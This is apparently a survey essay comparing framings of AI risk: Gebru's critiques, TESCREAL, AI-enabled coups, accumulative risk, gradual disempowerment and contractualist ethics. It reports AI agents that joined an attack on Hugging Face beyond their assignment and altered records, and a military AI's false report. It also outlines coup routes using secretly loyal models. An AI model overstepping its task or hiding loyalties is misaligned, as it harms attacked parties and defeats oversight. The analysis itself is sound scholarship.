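Gebru still considers language models stochastic parrots. She told 澎湃新闻 that developers have added a great deal to them since GPT-3 without changing how they work underneath, so nobody should rely on their output even when it happens to be true. Her main example comes from American media coverage, described by her interviewer, of a US military AI system that wrongly identified an ordinary merchant ship as carrying nuclear material. Forces were preparing to stop and board the ship when an officer realised that an AI had written the report and that it was false.

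Gebru said that information made up by a chatbot had almost started a war between two countries. Her interviewer cited reports only of a planned boarding that might have led to a conflict. Even so, those reports support her view that companies should not sell such systems for military decisions without thorough checks, and that officers who rely on unverified output share the blame.

July's events are harder to fit into her account. Gebru explains them by saying that OpenAI had trained its models to exploit security flaws, but this means accepting that they were able to attack a real company. The effect on Hugging Face was the same whether or not the models understood what they were doing. Her explanation also does not account for METR's finding that agents joined in after recognising that the attack was outside their assignment. Current systems are therefore faulty products, but it no longer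 follows that they are not powerful agents.

A system can be both unreliable and powerful, because reliability is how often it does what people want and power is how much it can bring about. Suppose an attacking program has a 5% chance of breaking into a computer each time it tries. A product that failed 19 times out of 20 would be useless, but if the program's attempts are independent, it has a better than 99% chance of getting in at least once in a hundred tries. A failed attempt does little to set it back, and it can easily check whether an attempt worked.

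In other work, a single error can cause serious harm. A program that is right 99% of the time has only about a 37% chance of making a hundred independent decisions without a mistake. If nobody checks those decisions, a family may wrongly receive a ruinous demand for payment, or troops may board the wrong ship. The same model could therefore be alarmingly good at hacking but too unreliable for intelligence reports.

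Software with limited abilities can also have great power if an institution relies on its output. The Dutch program was crude by today's standards, but it affected thousands of lives because a government acted on its scores.

Gebru also has an argument about testing that does not depend on whether models are parrots. In a 2024 paper with the philosopher Émile Torres, she argued that a system meant to do anything is inherently unsafe. Jaiswal (2025) explains in *The TESCREAL Bundle* that engineers cannot design proper tests for a system unless they know what it is for. They can test an X-ray reading program on X-rays, but they have no complete list of what people will ask a general chatbot to do. Carlsmith has a similar worry, that a system might behave well in testing and seek power in a situation nobody tested. Gebru and Torres conclude that companies should build narrow tools, while most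 safety researchers look for better ways to test and control general ones.

### Why control by a few is hard to undo

Human rights advocates writing in Just Security complain that a handful of corporations in the United States, Western Europe and China monopolise computing power, AI chips and infrastructure. Someone whose bank, employer and welfare office all use the same company's model cannot easily avoid the model's mistakes, and often will not know which company made it.

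Concentration also makes the harm harder to discover, because the companies employ or fund many of the people who could find it. Gebru described AI research as "corporate-driven and sloppy" in Satyanarayana's *Timnit Gebru* (2026) and wants it funded by sources other than corporations and the military. Her departure from Google supports this part of the argument, since a company that disliked a paper could end its author's employment.

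She extends the complaint to METR. She told 澎湃新闻 that effective altruists fund it, naming Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, and that evaluators and company staff belong to the same social circle. She would rather have experienced cybersecurity specialists examine the companies. Her suspicion is a good reason to want a second investigation with different funding. But METR did report that OpenAI gave the agents impossible tasks and failed to keep them apart, which is the kind of carelessness she accuses the company of.

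Gebru is even stricter about people who leave the companies with warnings. She gives their claims no weight unless they publish their data and code and let other academics check the work. This standard is sensible for a scientific claim, such as that models are improving themselves, but as a general rule it is awkward for a critic of corporate power, because the company owns the data and code. Journalists exposed much of what is known about the tobacco and oil industries with the help of insiders who could not have met this standard either.

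The Dutch affair suggests that undoing this sort of harm takes outside pressure and a long time. The tax authority held the parents' files and gave some of them copies with most of the text blacked out. Two news organisations and a few stubborn members of parliament eventually forced the facts to be made public, and families were still waiting for compensation years later. The parents were at least represented in parliament, but they would have no vote over the managers of a company in California if its system harmed them.

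Gebru therefore distrusts proposals to slow AI down, which she thinks assume that AI can develop in only one direction and that people can choose only how fast. She would like small organisations to build small models for particular tasks. One of her examples is Te Hiku Media, a New Zealand company that makes tools for reviving a language. Small models like these are easier to test, and their users can have a say in them.

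A safety researcher would worry that while some developers build small models, a large company or an army could still train a dangerous one. Spreading control is not always safer, either. If every country and company had a highly capable general model, no single one could dominate, but the doomsday cultist in Nielsen's example could get help more easily. Gebru's proposal avoids that problem only if nobody builds such models, and stopping companies from building them would take a good deal of power over those companies.

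### TESCREAL and the origin of an idea

In their 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres asked why so many companies want to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, roughly AI that can do any mental task a human can. According to AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, the term has become central to the companies' marketing. Gebru and Torres traced the goal to seven older, overlapping movements, whose initials spell TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Several are about improving human beings, creating superior minds or settling space. Rationalism here means a community that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded to improve people's reasoning, and longtermism is the view that effects on the far future matter greatly in ethics.

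According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's institute, DAIR, the values behind much of the pursuit of AGI are rooted in twentieth-century eugenics, the attempt to breed better humans. The main link is transhumanism, a word popularised in 1957 by the biologist Julian Huxley, who soon afterwards became president of the British Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres also point to shared members, a preoccupation with IQ, and a belief in a coming paradise or apocalypse. They argue that eugenicists' contempt for supposedly inferior people survives in the present movement, and that the systems it builds harm marginalised groups as a result. At an event reported in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru said that eugenics had been her main interest from the start.

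In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan grants that the label draws attention to assumptions that people in Silicon Valley rarely notice they share. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both think AI will largely determine the future. Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven views as holding them all. Many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. Brennan adds that the real disagreement is factual, because people who expect AI to cause extinction within decades will worry about it whatever they think of transhumanism.

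Whether an idea's origin has any bearing on its truth is a harder question. The genetic fallacy is rejecting a belief merely because of where it came from. The Blog of the APA's *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (2021) gives the example of smoking bans, which the Nazis also introduced. Plenty of independent evidence still shows that smoking is harmful. *Against TESCREALISM* objects that, if we reason from an idea's origin, anyone with a eugenicist great-great-grandfather would also be a eugenicist.

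The origin of a belief is sometimes relevant, however. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, distinguishes between showing that a belief is false and showing that someone has no good reason to hold it. If a person believes something because a toy fortune-telling ball gave that answer, the belief is unjustified, but the ball is right about half the time. A critic could use a belief's origin to show that it is probably false only if the source were usually wrong, and such sources are rare.

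The history of eugenics therefore cannot show that an AI takeover is unlikely. Julian Huxley's beliefs have no bearing on whether the agents altered records in July. But the history can weaken the evidence from researchers who give similar probabilities of catastrophe. Their agreement counts for less if they read the same few authors and took jobs with the same donors, because then their opinions are not independent. Carlsmith made a similar admission about the people he talks to. The argument has less force against Geoffrey Hinton, who had spent decades on neural networks before he began to warn about them, and very little against Volker Türk.

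Critics who dismiss a view because of its origins also risk having their own views dismissed the same way. Srinivasan (2019) points out in *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking* that almost everyone's moral and philosophical beliefs depend on where they grew up and what they studied. Gebru's views, for example, have origins in academic social science and political activism, and an opponent could dismiss them on those grounds.

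Srinivasan thinks studying the history of an idea can still be valuable as a way to learn what effects the idea has. This is the best way to read the TESCREAL paper. If the promise of a superior mind helps companies raise money, excuse harm to poorly paid workers and present themselves as guardians of humanity, that is worth knowing even if such a mind is possible. Showing this requires evidence about what companies and donors do today, and a record of their lobbying would be more useful for that than the history of their ideas.

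### AI-enabled coups

Some safety researchers have their own theory of concentrated power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, asked how a few people could use advanced AI to seize control of a country. In these cases, the AI stays under the control of the people using it. Carlsmith left such cases out of his estimate.

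The argument starts from the premise that rulers have always needed other people's cooperation. In August 1991, when Soviet hardliners tried to take power in Moscow, their special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, police and civil servants, a leader would no longer need people who might refuse.

Davidson and his colleagues describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace officials and troops with AI that openly obeys only the leader. A company's chief executive, or a single employee, could secretly train models to be loyal to them, and those models could pass the loyalty on to successors they help build. An army might then use those successors without anyone else knowing about the loyalty. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems for itself and use them to plan, hack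 and design weapons before anyone else had anything comparable.

Their proposed remedies include training models to refuse to help with a coup, having outsiders search models for hidden loyalties, and making sure armies buy AI from more than one supplier. They also want companies to share information about what their best systems can do and let several independent groups use them, so that no clique has an exclusive advantage.

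Gebru could agree with much of this theory. In it, the culprits are presidents and company heads, the machine's obedience is part of the problem, and leaders' good intentions offer no protection. The theory also takes her claim about irreversible harm to its extreme. The Dutch families had journalists, members of parliament and voters on their side. But after a successful coup of this kind, a strike or a mutiny might no longer threaten the government, because it would not depend on workers or soldiers.

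Davidson and his colleagues disagree with Gebru about when concentrated power becomes a grave danger. They are mainly concerned with AI that could replace most of the people on whom a state depends. Such AI would have to be far more dependable than the system that misidentified the merchant ship, and Gebru does not believe that language models can become that dependable. She thinks the injustice has already begun, and that a company can be too powerful without overthrowing a government. One of the main remedies is to train models to refuse illegal orders, including orders from the company's own managers. She would have trouble trusting this too, because the company itself would do the training.

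The theory also creates a problem within AI safety, because tight security makes models harder to steal but can leave fewer people able to notice what insiders are doing with them. Christiano wants companies to protect their models from thieves, and others would let only a few closely guarded laboratories train the strongest systems. Davidson and his colleagues also want strong security, because a thief could use a stolen model in a coup too, but they have to combine it with outside access that security staff will usually want to restrict.

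## Catastrophe by accumulation of smaller harms

Gebru considers AI's present injustices grave whether or not they endanger humanity's survival, and many safety researchers treat them as a separate, lesser problem. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, rejects this separation, arguing in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) that such harms could add up to an existential catastrophe without any machine seizing power.

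### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh calls an existential risk decisive if the catastrophe would come from one abrupt, overwhelming event. Her main example is Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, an imaginary superintelligence whose goal is to make paperclips. It takes over computers, factories and power grids to make more of them, and each takeover makes it harder to stop.

An accumulative risk comes from many less severe disruptions that weaken society's ability to absorb shocks and recover, until a further event causes a permanent collapse. Many AI systems, controlled by different companies and governments, contribute to the risk, and each disrupts only part of society at first. Kasirzadeh compares the process to climate change, in which no single emission matters much.

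The idea of a slow existential catastrophe is older than Kasirzadeh's paper, which presents the decisive view as the conventional one. Bostrom's 2002 paper mentioned a slow erosion of humanity's core values, and in 2019 Christiano wrote of a "slow-rolling catastrophe". Kasirzadeh quotes Ord, who uses "catastrophe" to mean "a single decisive event", but his inescapable dystopia could also come about gradually. She adds a connection between slow catastrophe and the harms that AI ethicists document.

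### The perfect storm

Kasirzadeh illustrates her hypothesis with a story set in 2040, when AI assistants run much of daily life and mirrors and refrigerators are online. She calls the story the "perfect storm MISTER", an acronym for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

Personalised propaganda and faked recordings fill the news. Someone who has believed one false story is easier to deceive with the next, and eventually people cannot trust even a message that seems to come from a friend. Meanwhile, criminals take over household devices and use them to attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to design deadlier germs.

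Governments also watch people more closely. When some citizens resist, governments respond with more surveillance, and other citizens stop saying what they think. This violates their rights to privacy and free expression. It also does practical damage, because people who are afraid to complain will not report failing public systems, and those who distrust their government may not believe it when it tells the truth.

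By this time, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Companies resist the taxes that would pay for a basic income, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into American and Chinese blocs, and automated trading makes markets unstable.

In Kasirzadeh's scenario, an AI-driven cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. False stories already in circulation deepen old divisions, and AI systems in hospitals and communications make more errors under the strain. Governments are too busy at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Kasirzadeh thinks civilisation might never recover.

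Two blackouts in New York lend some support to her main idea. In July 1977, when the city was in a fiscal crisis and many people were out of work, a blackout that lasted about a day led to widespread looting and more than 3,000 arrests. In August 2003, a far larger blackout cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, but there was very little looting in New York. The two blackouts differed in other ways, including the time of day they began, but the effects of a shock seem to depend heavily on the condition of the society it hits.

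New York recovered both times, though. The blackout in Kasirzadeh's story follows an attack on the power grids of three continents, which would be a disaster even for a healthy society. Engineered germs and a world war might also be existential dangers without the earlier harms. Her hypothesis would be easier to assess if the story used a shock that a healthy society would clearly survive.

### A numerical illustration

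The following example, with invented numbers, includes such a shock. A society starts with 100 points of resilience. Each of five harms removes 15 points, and the society regains 5 before the next one. The shock does 55 points of damage, and the society recovers unless the damage exceeds its remaining resilience.

| When the shock arrives | Resilience | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before any of the harms | 100 | Recovers |
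| After manipulation | 90 | Recovers |
| After insecurity | 80 | Recovers |
| After surveillance and lost trust | 70 | Recovers |
| After economic upheaval | 60 | Recovers |
| After rights violations | 50 | Never recovers |

The shock would not have destroyed this society at the start, and the five harms would not have destroyed it without the shock. If any one of the harms had not happened, the society would have had 60 points left and would have recovered. The rights violations therefore caused the collapse as much as the shock did.

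The outcome depends on how well the society recovers between harms. It would survive if it regained 10 points each time, which would leave it with 75 after all five, but not if it regained fewer than 6. Kasirzadeh also expects the harms to reinforce one another. If each harm slowed recovery, so that the society regained 5 points after the first, 4 after the second, and so on, it would have only 54 points after the fourth, and the shock would destroy it even without any rights violations.

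Nobody has measured a real society's resilience on such a scale, but people who work on food supplies are familiar with the problem. In *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, an expert on food and water warns that relying too heavily on one technology makes farming less resilient. Using a variety of crops and methods protects farmers in bad years, although it costs more when conditions are good.

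### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, published in January 2025, Jan Kulveit of Charles University in Prague, Raymond Douglas and colleagues described a slow catastrophe that can happen without a final shock. Society's main systems stop serving people, though they may work better than ever instead of breaking down as in Kasirzadeh's scenario.

Governments and companies heed people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions cannot function without workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. AI that did all the work these people do, better and more cheaply, would remove that reason.

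In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. So the economy mostly consists of people making things for other people. A company that requires humans to check its AI's decisions may lose business to faster rivals. Once firms expect AI to take over a kind of work, they have less reason to train people for it, which makes the replacement more likely.

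For a time, people might still live well on investments or state payments while having less and less say in what the economy does. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, until people struggle to afford necessities even though the economy is booming.

Culture has also depended on people, because a belief that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them. The Shakers, an American sect that required celibacy, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and have almost died out. If AI systems produced and passed on most of what people read and watch, a harmful idea could spread without healthy human followers. Kulveit and colleagues see an early, mostly harmless example in Sydney, the moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in 2023.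 Stories about Sydney became part of the training data for later models, and a few lines of text can make other companies' models imitate it.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest that a state living on taxes from AI companies might behave like one that lives on oil, which has less reason to give its citizens a say because it does not need their taxes. But Norway struck oil in 1969 and is still among the world's most democratic countries, probably because its institutions were already strong. Kulveit and colleagues also share the worry in *AI-Enabled Coups* that automated police and soldiers would not refuse orders. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that liberal democracy is a historical "aberration" that arose because states needed educated, free citizens to compete.

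One remedy is to tax the AI companies and share out the money. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people would then depend for their income on a state that no longer needed them. The companies could also use their profits to lobby against the tax, as tobacco companies used theirs to influence governments and public opinion.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) groups Kasirzadeh's and Kulveit's hypotheses together as "gradual loss of control". The label is slightly misleading, because in Kulveit's hypothesis, gradual disempowerment, every system might do exactly what its owner asked.

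### Rights violations as causes of existential risk

In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton told CNN that Gebru's concerns were different from his and not as "existentially serious". If Kasirzadeh is right, that contrast is mistaken for at least some harms. The Dutch benefits affair violated people's rights and also gave tens of thousands of families good reason to distrust the state. Even someone who cared only about humanity's survival would have a reason to prevent such scandals.

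Other researchers have begun to use the concept this way. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) cites Kasirzadeh to argue that safety researchers should study jobs and education, because lost prosperity and poorer learning could destabilise whole societies.

Kasirzadeh does not claim that every social harm has existential implications. A wrong done to a small, powerless group may hardly affect a society's resilience. In the numerical example, a rights violation that subtracted no points would not change the outcome, but its victims would have just as strong a complaint. People who protected rights only to prevent a collapse would have no reason to help them. The concept therefore gives safety researchers an additional reason to care about rights, but it would be a poor substitute for the ordinary reason, which is that violations wrong their victims.

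The meaning of "accumulative" is also starting to change. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) applies the word to harms that build up through everyday conversations with AI, and says these deserve sustained attention "just as existential AI risks do". This again separates accumulative risks from existential ones, a division Kasirzadeh wanted to remove.

### Could people recover?

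Humanity has recovered every time a civilisation has collapsed, but Kasirzadeh argues that the modern world is far more connected, so a failure in one region can quickly become global, as COVID-19 did. The pandemic showed that a shock can spread quickly, but it did not show that the damage would be permanent. The same connections also helped scientists in several countries produce vaccines within a year. The evidence is much stronger for the weaker version of Kasirzadeh's hypothesis, in which the accumulated harm is catastrophic but not existential.

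The word "existential" fits gradual disempowerment better because, if it were permanent, humanity would have lost its say over its own future, even if everyone lived comfortably. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) places the point of no return where people can no longer contest AI systems' decisions.

The philosopher Petr Jedlička doubts that people would let smaller harms build up into a catastrophe. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit describe only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out the resistance that new technology usually provokes. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers have gone on strike over AI. Jedlička also expects Europe, China and the United States to adopt AI at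 different speeds and under different rules, which makes a single, smooth worldwide decline less likely. He thinks the mere expectation of superintelligence could cause a "social singularity", his term for an upheaval big enough to redirect AI's development.

He is right that both papers say little about political conflict, though he somewhat overstates the omission. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues directly consider whether people would notice and organise. They answer that AI would help governments predict and suppress unrest, and that countries which held back would fall behind those that did not. The machine-breakers are a discouraging precedent because they lost. Jedlička accepts that their direct impact was often short-lived and that societies may not be able to correct themselves this time. Resistance could even make matters worse, since a violent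 revolt might be the shock that a weakened society could not absorb.

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, raises a different objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He argues that if wages disappeared, income would go to the owners of capital, who are people. They could have AI invest for them, and truthful AI advisers could warn them if they were losing control. A few dozen people run the leading companies and governments, and Davidson sees no convincing reason why they would all lose power by competing with each other. He guesses that everyone losing power despite AI being aligned is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

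But people can own something without controlling it. Britain collects taxes in the King's name, though the King has no say in how much people pay or how the government spends the money. Company directors and presidents could likewise become figureheads for organisations that AI systems run. The comparison also supports Davidson, because English kings noticed that they were losing power, as Charles I did when Parliament fought a civil war against him and beheaded him.

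Davidson later worked out a version that he found more convincing than he had expected. In it, about twenty leading AI companies compete in several rival blocs. Customers prefer AI that flatters them and plays down the long-term danger, and they adopt beliefs that justify handing over more control. People who still want the truth use AI less and lose influence.

Davidson's main objection is little comfort to most people. If a few owners and officials kept all the power, nearly everyone else would still have lost theirs, without anyone needing to stage a coup. If most people could never regain it, this might be one of Ord's inescapable dystopias. Davidson's better reason for optimism is that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, though how much time depends on whether people can tell that it is happening.

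### Can anyone measure it?

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, the share of popular content that people create, and the complexity of new laws. They admit that nobody yet knows how to tell helpful AI from AI that displaces human influence, or where the tipping points are. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that gradual disempowerment needs a clearer formal definition even for military systems alone, and that people might not detect it until they had given up their authority.

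Kasirzadeh leaves her thresholds open too. To the objection that accumulative risk is too complex to predict, she responds by calling for better monitoring and computer simulations. That is a sensible research plan, but until someone carries it out, almost any bad news about AI can look like a step towards collapse. Estimates therefore vary widely. Kulveit and colleagues quote the researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 estimated a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result.

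Researchers also need a baseline. *The Many Paths to Permanent Disempowerment* observes that even now, most citizens of a democracy might want a particular data centre switched off and be unable to get it done because of legal protections. But they can still get it done more slowly, by electing a government that changes the law. A useful measure would show whether they were losing that option.

Two studies have measured narrower effects. One of them, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), placed a simulated AI assistant in small grid worlds with a user and a bystander. Helping the user reduced the bystander's power to affect what happened next in 27% to 96% of the generated settings, depending mainly on the assistant's objective. The assistant did not need a hostile goal to do this, but a grid world is much simpler than an economy.

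*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined about 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the model might distort a user's view of reality or their values, or lead them to act against those values. Severe cases turned up in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The study does not treat merely deferring to an AI as disempowerment, and disempowerment in a single conversation is very different from a permanent loss of political power. But users tended to give higher ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them, so a company that relied on customer satisfaction would not notice the problem.

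## How the framings weigh numbers, probability and consent

People would still disagree about which of the dangers described so far to prevent first, even if researchers could measure them all and everyone accepted the results. Some would multiply each loss by its probability and start with the largest product. Others would ask whom each danger would hurt, how badly, and whether those people had agreed to the risk.

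### Adding up expected losses

The expected value of a choice is the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. A ticket with a 1% chance of winning £1,000 has an expected value of £10. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom applied this method to human survival. He assumed that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value does not depend on when it happens or whether the person exists yet. If a billion people at a time could live on Earth for another billion years, at least 10 quadrillion future lives are possible. Lowering the risk of losing them by a millionth of one percentage point is then worth at least 100 million lives.

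Bostrom concluded from this that we should maximise the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe, a rule he called "maxipok". Ord agrees that the loss would be enormous, but he also gives reasons to prevent it that don't depend on multiplication, such as what people owe to the earlier generations whose work they would be throwing away.

### Justifying a risk to each person

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued for contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if nobody could justify it by principles that others could not reasonably reject. Curran, in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, explains that contractualism limits adding up well-being across people in two ways. People may object to a principle only because of what it does to them, not because it lowers the world's total well-being. Their complaints are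 also compared one against one, so a hundred headaches never outweigh a death.

Scanlon's best-known example is a technician trapped in a television station and receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks the station should rescue him at once, however many people are watching. Human rights limit trade-offs in a similar way, since a government cannot justify torturing one person by adding up small benefits to everyone else.

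Risk makes contractualism harder to apply, because nobody knows in advance who will have the complaint. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless they receive one of two vaccines. The safer vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The riskier one gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying, so about 1,000 will die. Frick would choose the riskier vaccine because it gives every child better prospects. His reasoning follows the *ex ante* version of contractualism, which compares people's prospects before anyone knows the result. The *ex post* version compares the harms people end up suffering, and its supporters would choose the safer vaccine because a death is worse than a paralysed leg.

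Scanlon has become less confident in his own theory. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism* (2025), he writes that developing a specific moral theory from the idea of justifying actions to others "may well have been" a mistake. He still finds the idea itself appealing.

### Eight billion people and one million prisoners

Suppose a government can stop only one of two projects. One is an AI experiment with a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive. The other is a faulty police system that will certainly lead officers to detain a million innocent people for a year each.

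The experiment's expected death toll is 80 million. If the average person has 40 years left to live, that comes to 3.2 billion years of life. Even if a year of wrongful detention is as bad as losing a year of life, the police system causes the equivalent of only a million lost years. Someone who adds up losses will therefore stop the experiment, unless they think a year of wrongful detention is more than 3,200 times as bad as losing a year of life. But the answer also depends on what else they count, especially if the chance of extinction is only one in a million.

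| Way of counting | 1% chance of extinction | One-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|
| Add up losses to living people | Stop the experiment (80 million expected deaths) | Stop the police system (8,000 expected deaths) |
| Include 10 quadrillion future lives | Stop the experiment (100 trillion lives) | Stop the experiment (10 billion lives) |
| Include them, but ignore chances below 1 in 10,000 | Stop the experiment | Stop the police system |
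| Compare one person's complaint with another's | Stop the police system (about 5 months against a year) | Stop the police system (21 minutes against a year) |

The case for ignoring tiny probabilities is that they can otherwise dominate every decision. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, points out that even crossing a street has a minute chance of setting off a global catastrophe, and nobody could live by such calculations. He gives "very serious weight" to the 8,000 expected deaths from a one-in-a-million risk, but will not condemn the risk on that basis alone.

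A fixed cut-off has problems too. The philosopher Price and the historian Connelly hold that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. A company could also divide a 1% risk into 10,000 steps, each with a one-in-a-million risk that falls below the cut-off. Häggström makes a similar point about the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who would not halt AI development for a risk of extinction below 2%. If companies took a 2% risk with each new model, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

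Contractualists refuse to add up different people's losses, which is why the last row of the table puts a million prisoners ahead of the whole human race. That ranking may seem perverse, but it depends on the size of the risk. For someone with 40 years left, a 1% chance of death is an average loss of 0.4 years, less than the year a prisoner loses. At a 10% risk, the same person would lose four years on average and would have the stronger complaint. Contractualists therefore have as much reason as anyone to care whether the true risk is closer to Christiano's 10% than to 1%.

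These complaints get no stronger if contractualists look at eventual harms instead of prospects. If everyone faced a separate 1% risk, about 80 million people would almost certainly die, and an *ex post* contractualist could appeal to those deaths. But as Curran points out, AI either goes rogue or it does not, and neither outcome is one in which 80 million people die, so all 8 billion complaints remain discounted by 99%. She concludes that contractualists can find only weak claims in favour of most attempts to protect the far future, because each attempt changes the probabilities so little. Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism, then AMF* (the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets) also uses contractualism to challenge the idea that existential risk should come before everything else.

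Curran considers a serious objection to comparing complaints one by one. In the example, a volcano has a 0.05% chance of killing a city's 10 million people, and the government can either make the city safe or pay to cure one dying man, Donald. The comparison favours Donald, yet a government that left the city unprotected would seem to be failing in its duty. Curran replies that a government can justify a whole programme of defences against volcanoes, floods and earthquakes, because over time some of them will certainly save lives. She doubts that anyone could assemble enough attempts to prevent far-future catastrophes to be similarly confident that some would succeed. She also admits that this reasoning could justify a useless project if it were added to a successful programme.

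Curran's doubt applies to interventions with tiny effects. A safety rule that halved a 10% risk of extinction this decade would raise each living person's chance of survival by five percentage points. Any contractualist would say this gives each person a strong claim to the rule, even without considering the far future.

### Taking the gamble without consent

The discussion so far has been about which harm a government should prevent. Whether a company may run the experiment at all is a different question, because each at-risk person's complaint must then be weighed against what others would gain from the experiment. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising bridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks for the passengers' consent, which any sane passenger would refuse.

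Someone who takes rights seriously can therefore condemn the gamble without adding up harms across people. If a company exposed a single stranger to a 1% risk of death without her consent, she would have a good complaint. Eight billion people would each have the same complaint, and a claim to protection from their governments. A right against all risk would be absurd, because everyone imposes small risks on others, for instance by driving. But Britain's safety regulator has treated a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 as the most that an industry should normally impose on the public, and the experiment's risk is a hundred times higher.

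*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) gives the strongest case for building superintelligence despite the risk. Unlike Bostrom's argument about 10 quadrillion future lives, it counts only people who are already alive. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since everyone alive will otherwise die. If superintelligence could keep people as healthy as 20-year-olds, their remaining life expectancy would rise from about 40 years to 1,400. People would then live longer on average if it were built, as long as the chance of it immediately killing everyone was below 97%. If it added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

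This is awkward for Frick's version of contractualism. Frick chose the riskier vaccine because it improved every child's prospects, and if Bostrom's assumptions are right, the gamble improves nearly everyone's. But the 97% figure comes from comparing an immediate launch with never launching. When Bostrom allows for waiting while safety improves, the best choice in his models is often a delay, usually of less than ten years. A contractualist could then say each person has a complaint against a risk that a short wait would have reduced.

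In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. A surgeon who correctly calculates that an operation would lengthen a patient's life still needs the patient's permission. Häggström thinks most people would reject a chance of living to 1,000 if it came with even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030. He concedes that giving everyone a veto would amount to a ban, and asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

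A majority vote would be much better than a decision by a few companies, but it would not fully answer the complaint. If 60% agreed, more than 3 billion people would still face the risk against their will. Democracies routinely impose small risks on people who object, such as those from roads and power stations. It is much less clear that a majority may impose a 1% risk of death on everyone else for the sake of longer lives.

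### Four hard cases

Four imaginary cases show where the framings agree. In one, a tyrant rules the world through AI that obeys every order. In another, benevolent AI guardians govern contented people who can never take power back. In a third, AI suddenly and painlessly kills everyone. In the fourth, a biased benefits system wrongs a small minority and has no wider effect.

| | Tyrant with obedient AI | Benevolent guardians | Painless extinction | Biased system |
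|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | Existential if permanent | Disputed | Existential | Minor |
| Human rights | Grave violation | Violates political rights | Mass killing | Violation that requires a remedy |
| Dignity | Grave loss | Grave loss | Mass killing | Serious wrong |
| Injustice and power | Extreme injustice | Power without accountability | Mass killing | Serious injustice |
| Accumulation | Possible result of many harms | Possible result of many harms | Decisive, not accumulative | No contribution |

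Nearly everyone condemns a tyrant who rules with AI, but Carlsmith's argument does not cover this case because nobody has lost control of a machine. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, argue from the history of technology that the people who control a technology are more dangerous than the technology itself. The framings disagree about how much it matters how long the tyranny lasts. Bostrom places an "ephemeral global tyranny" outside the existential category in his chart of risks. If the regime fell after thirty years and humanity recovered, someone concerned mainly with the far future would rank it well below extinction, even though the recovery would not help a prisoner who had died in the tenth year.

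**The guardians.** Expected value reasoning can count for or against the guardians, depending on what has value. If only happiness counts, guardians who kept quadrillions of people happy might produce one of the best possible futures. If people's ability to change course also matters, the same future is an inescapable dystopia in Ord's sense, even though living conditions are pleasant. The guardians also violate the right to political participation, which people keep even when they are content. Gebru's allies would ask who decided what counts as benevolent.

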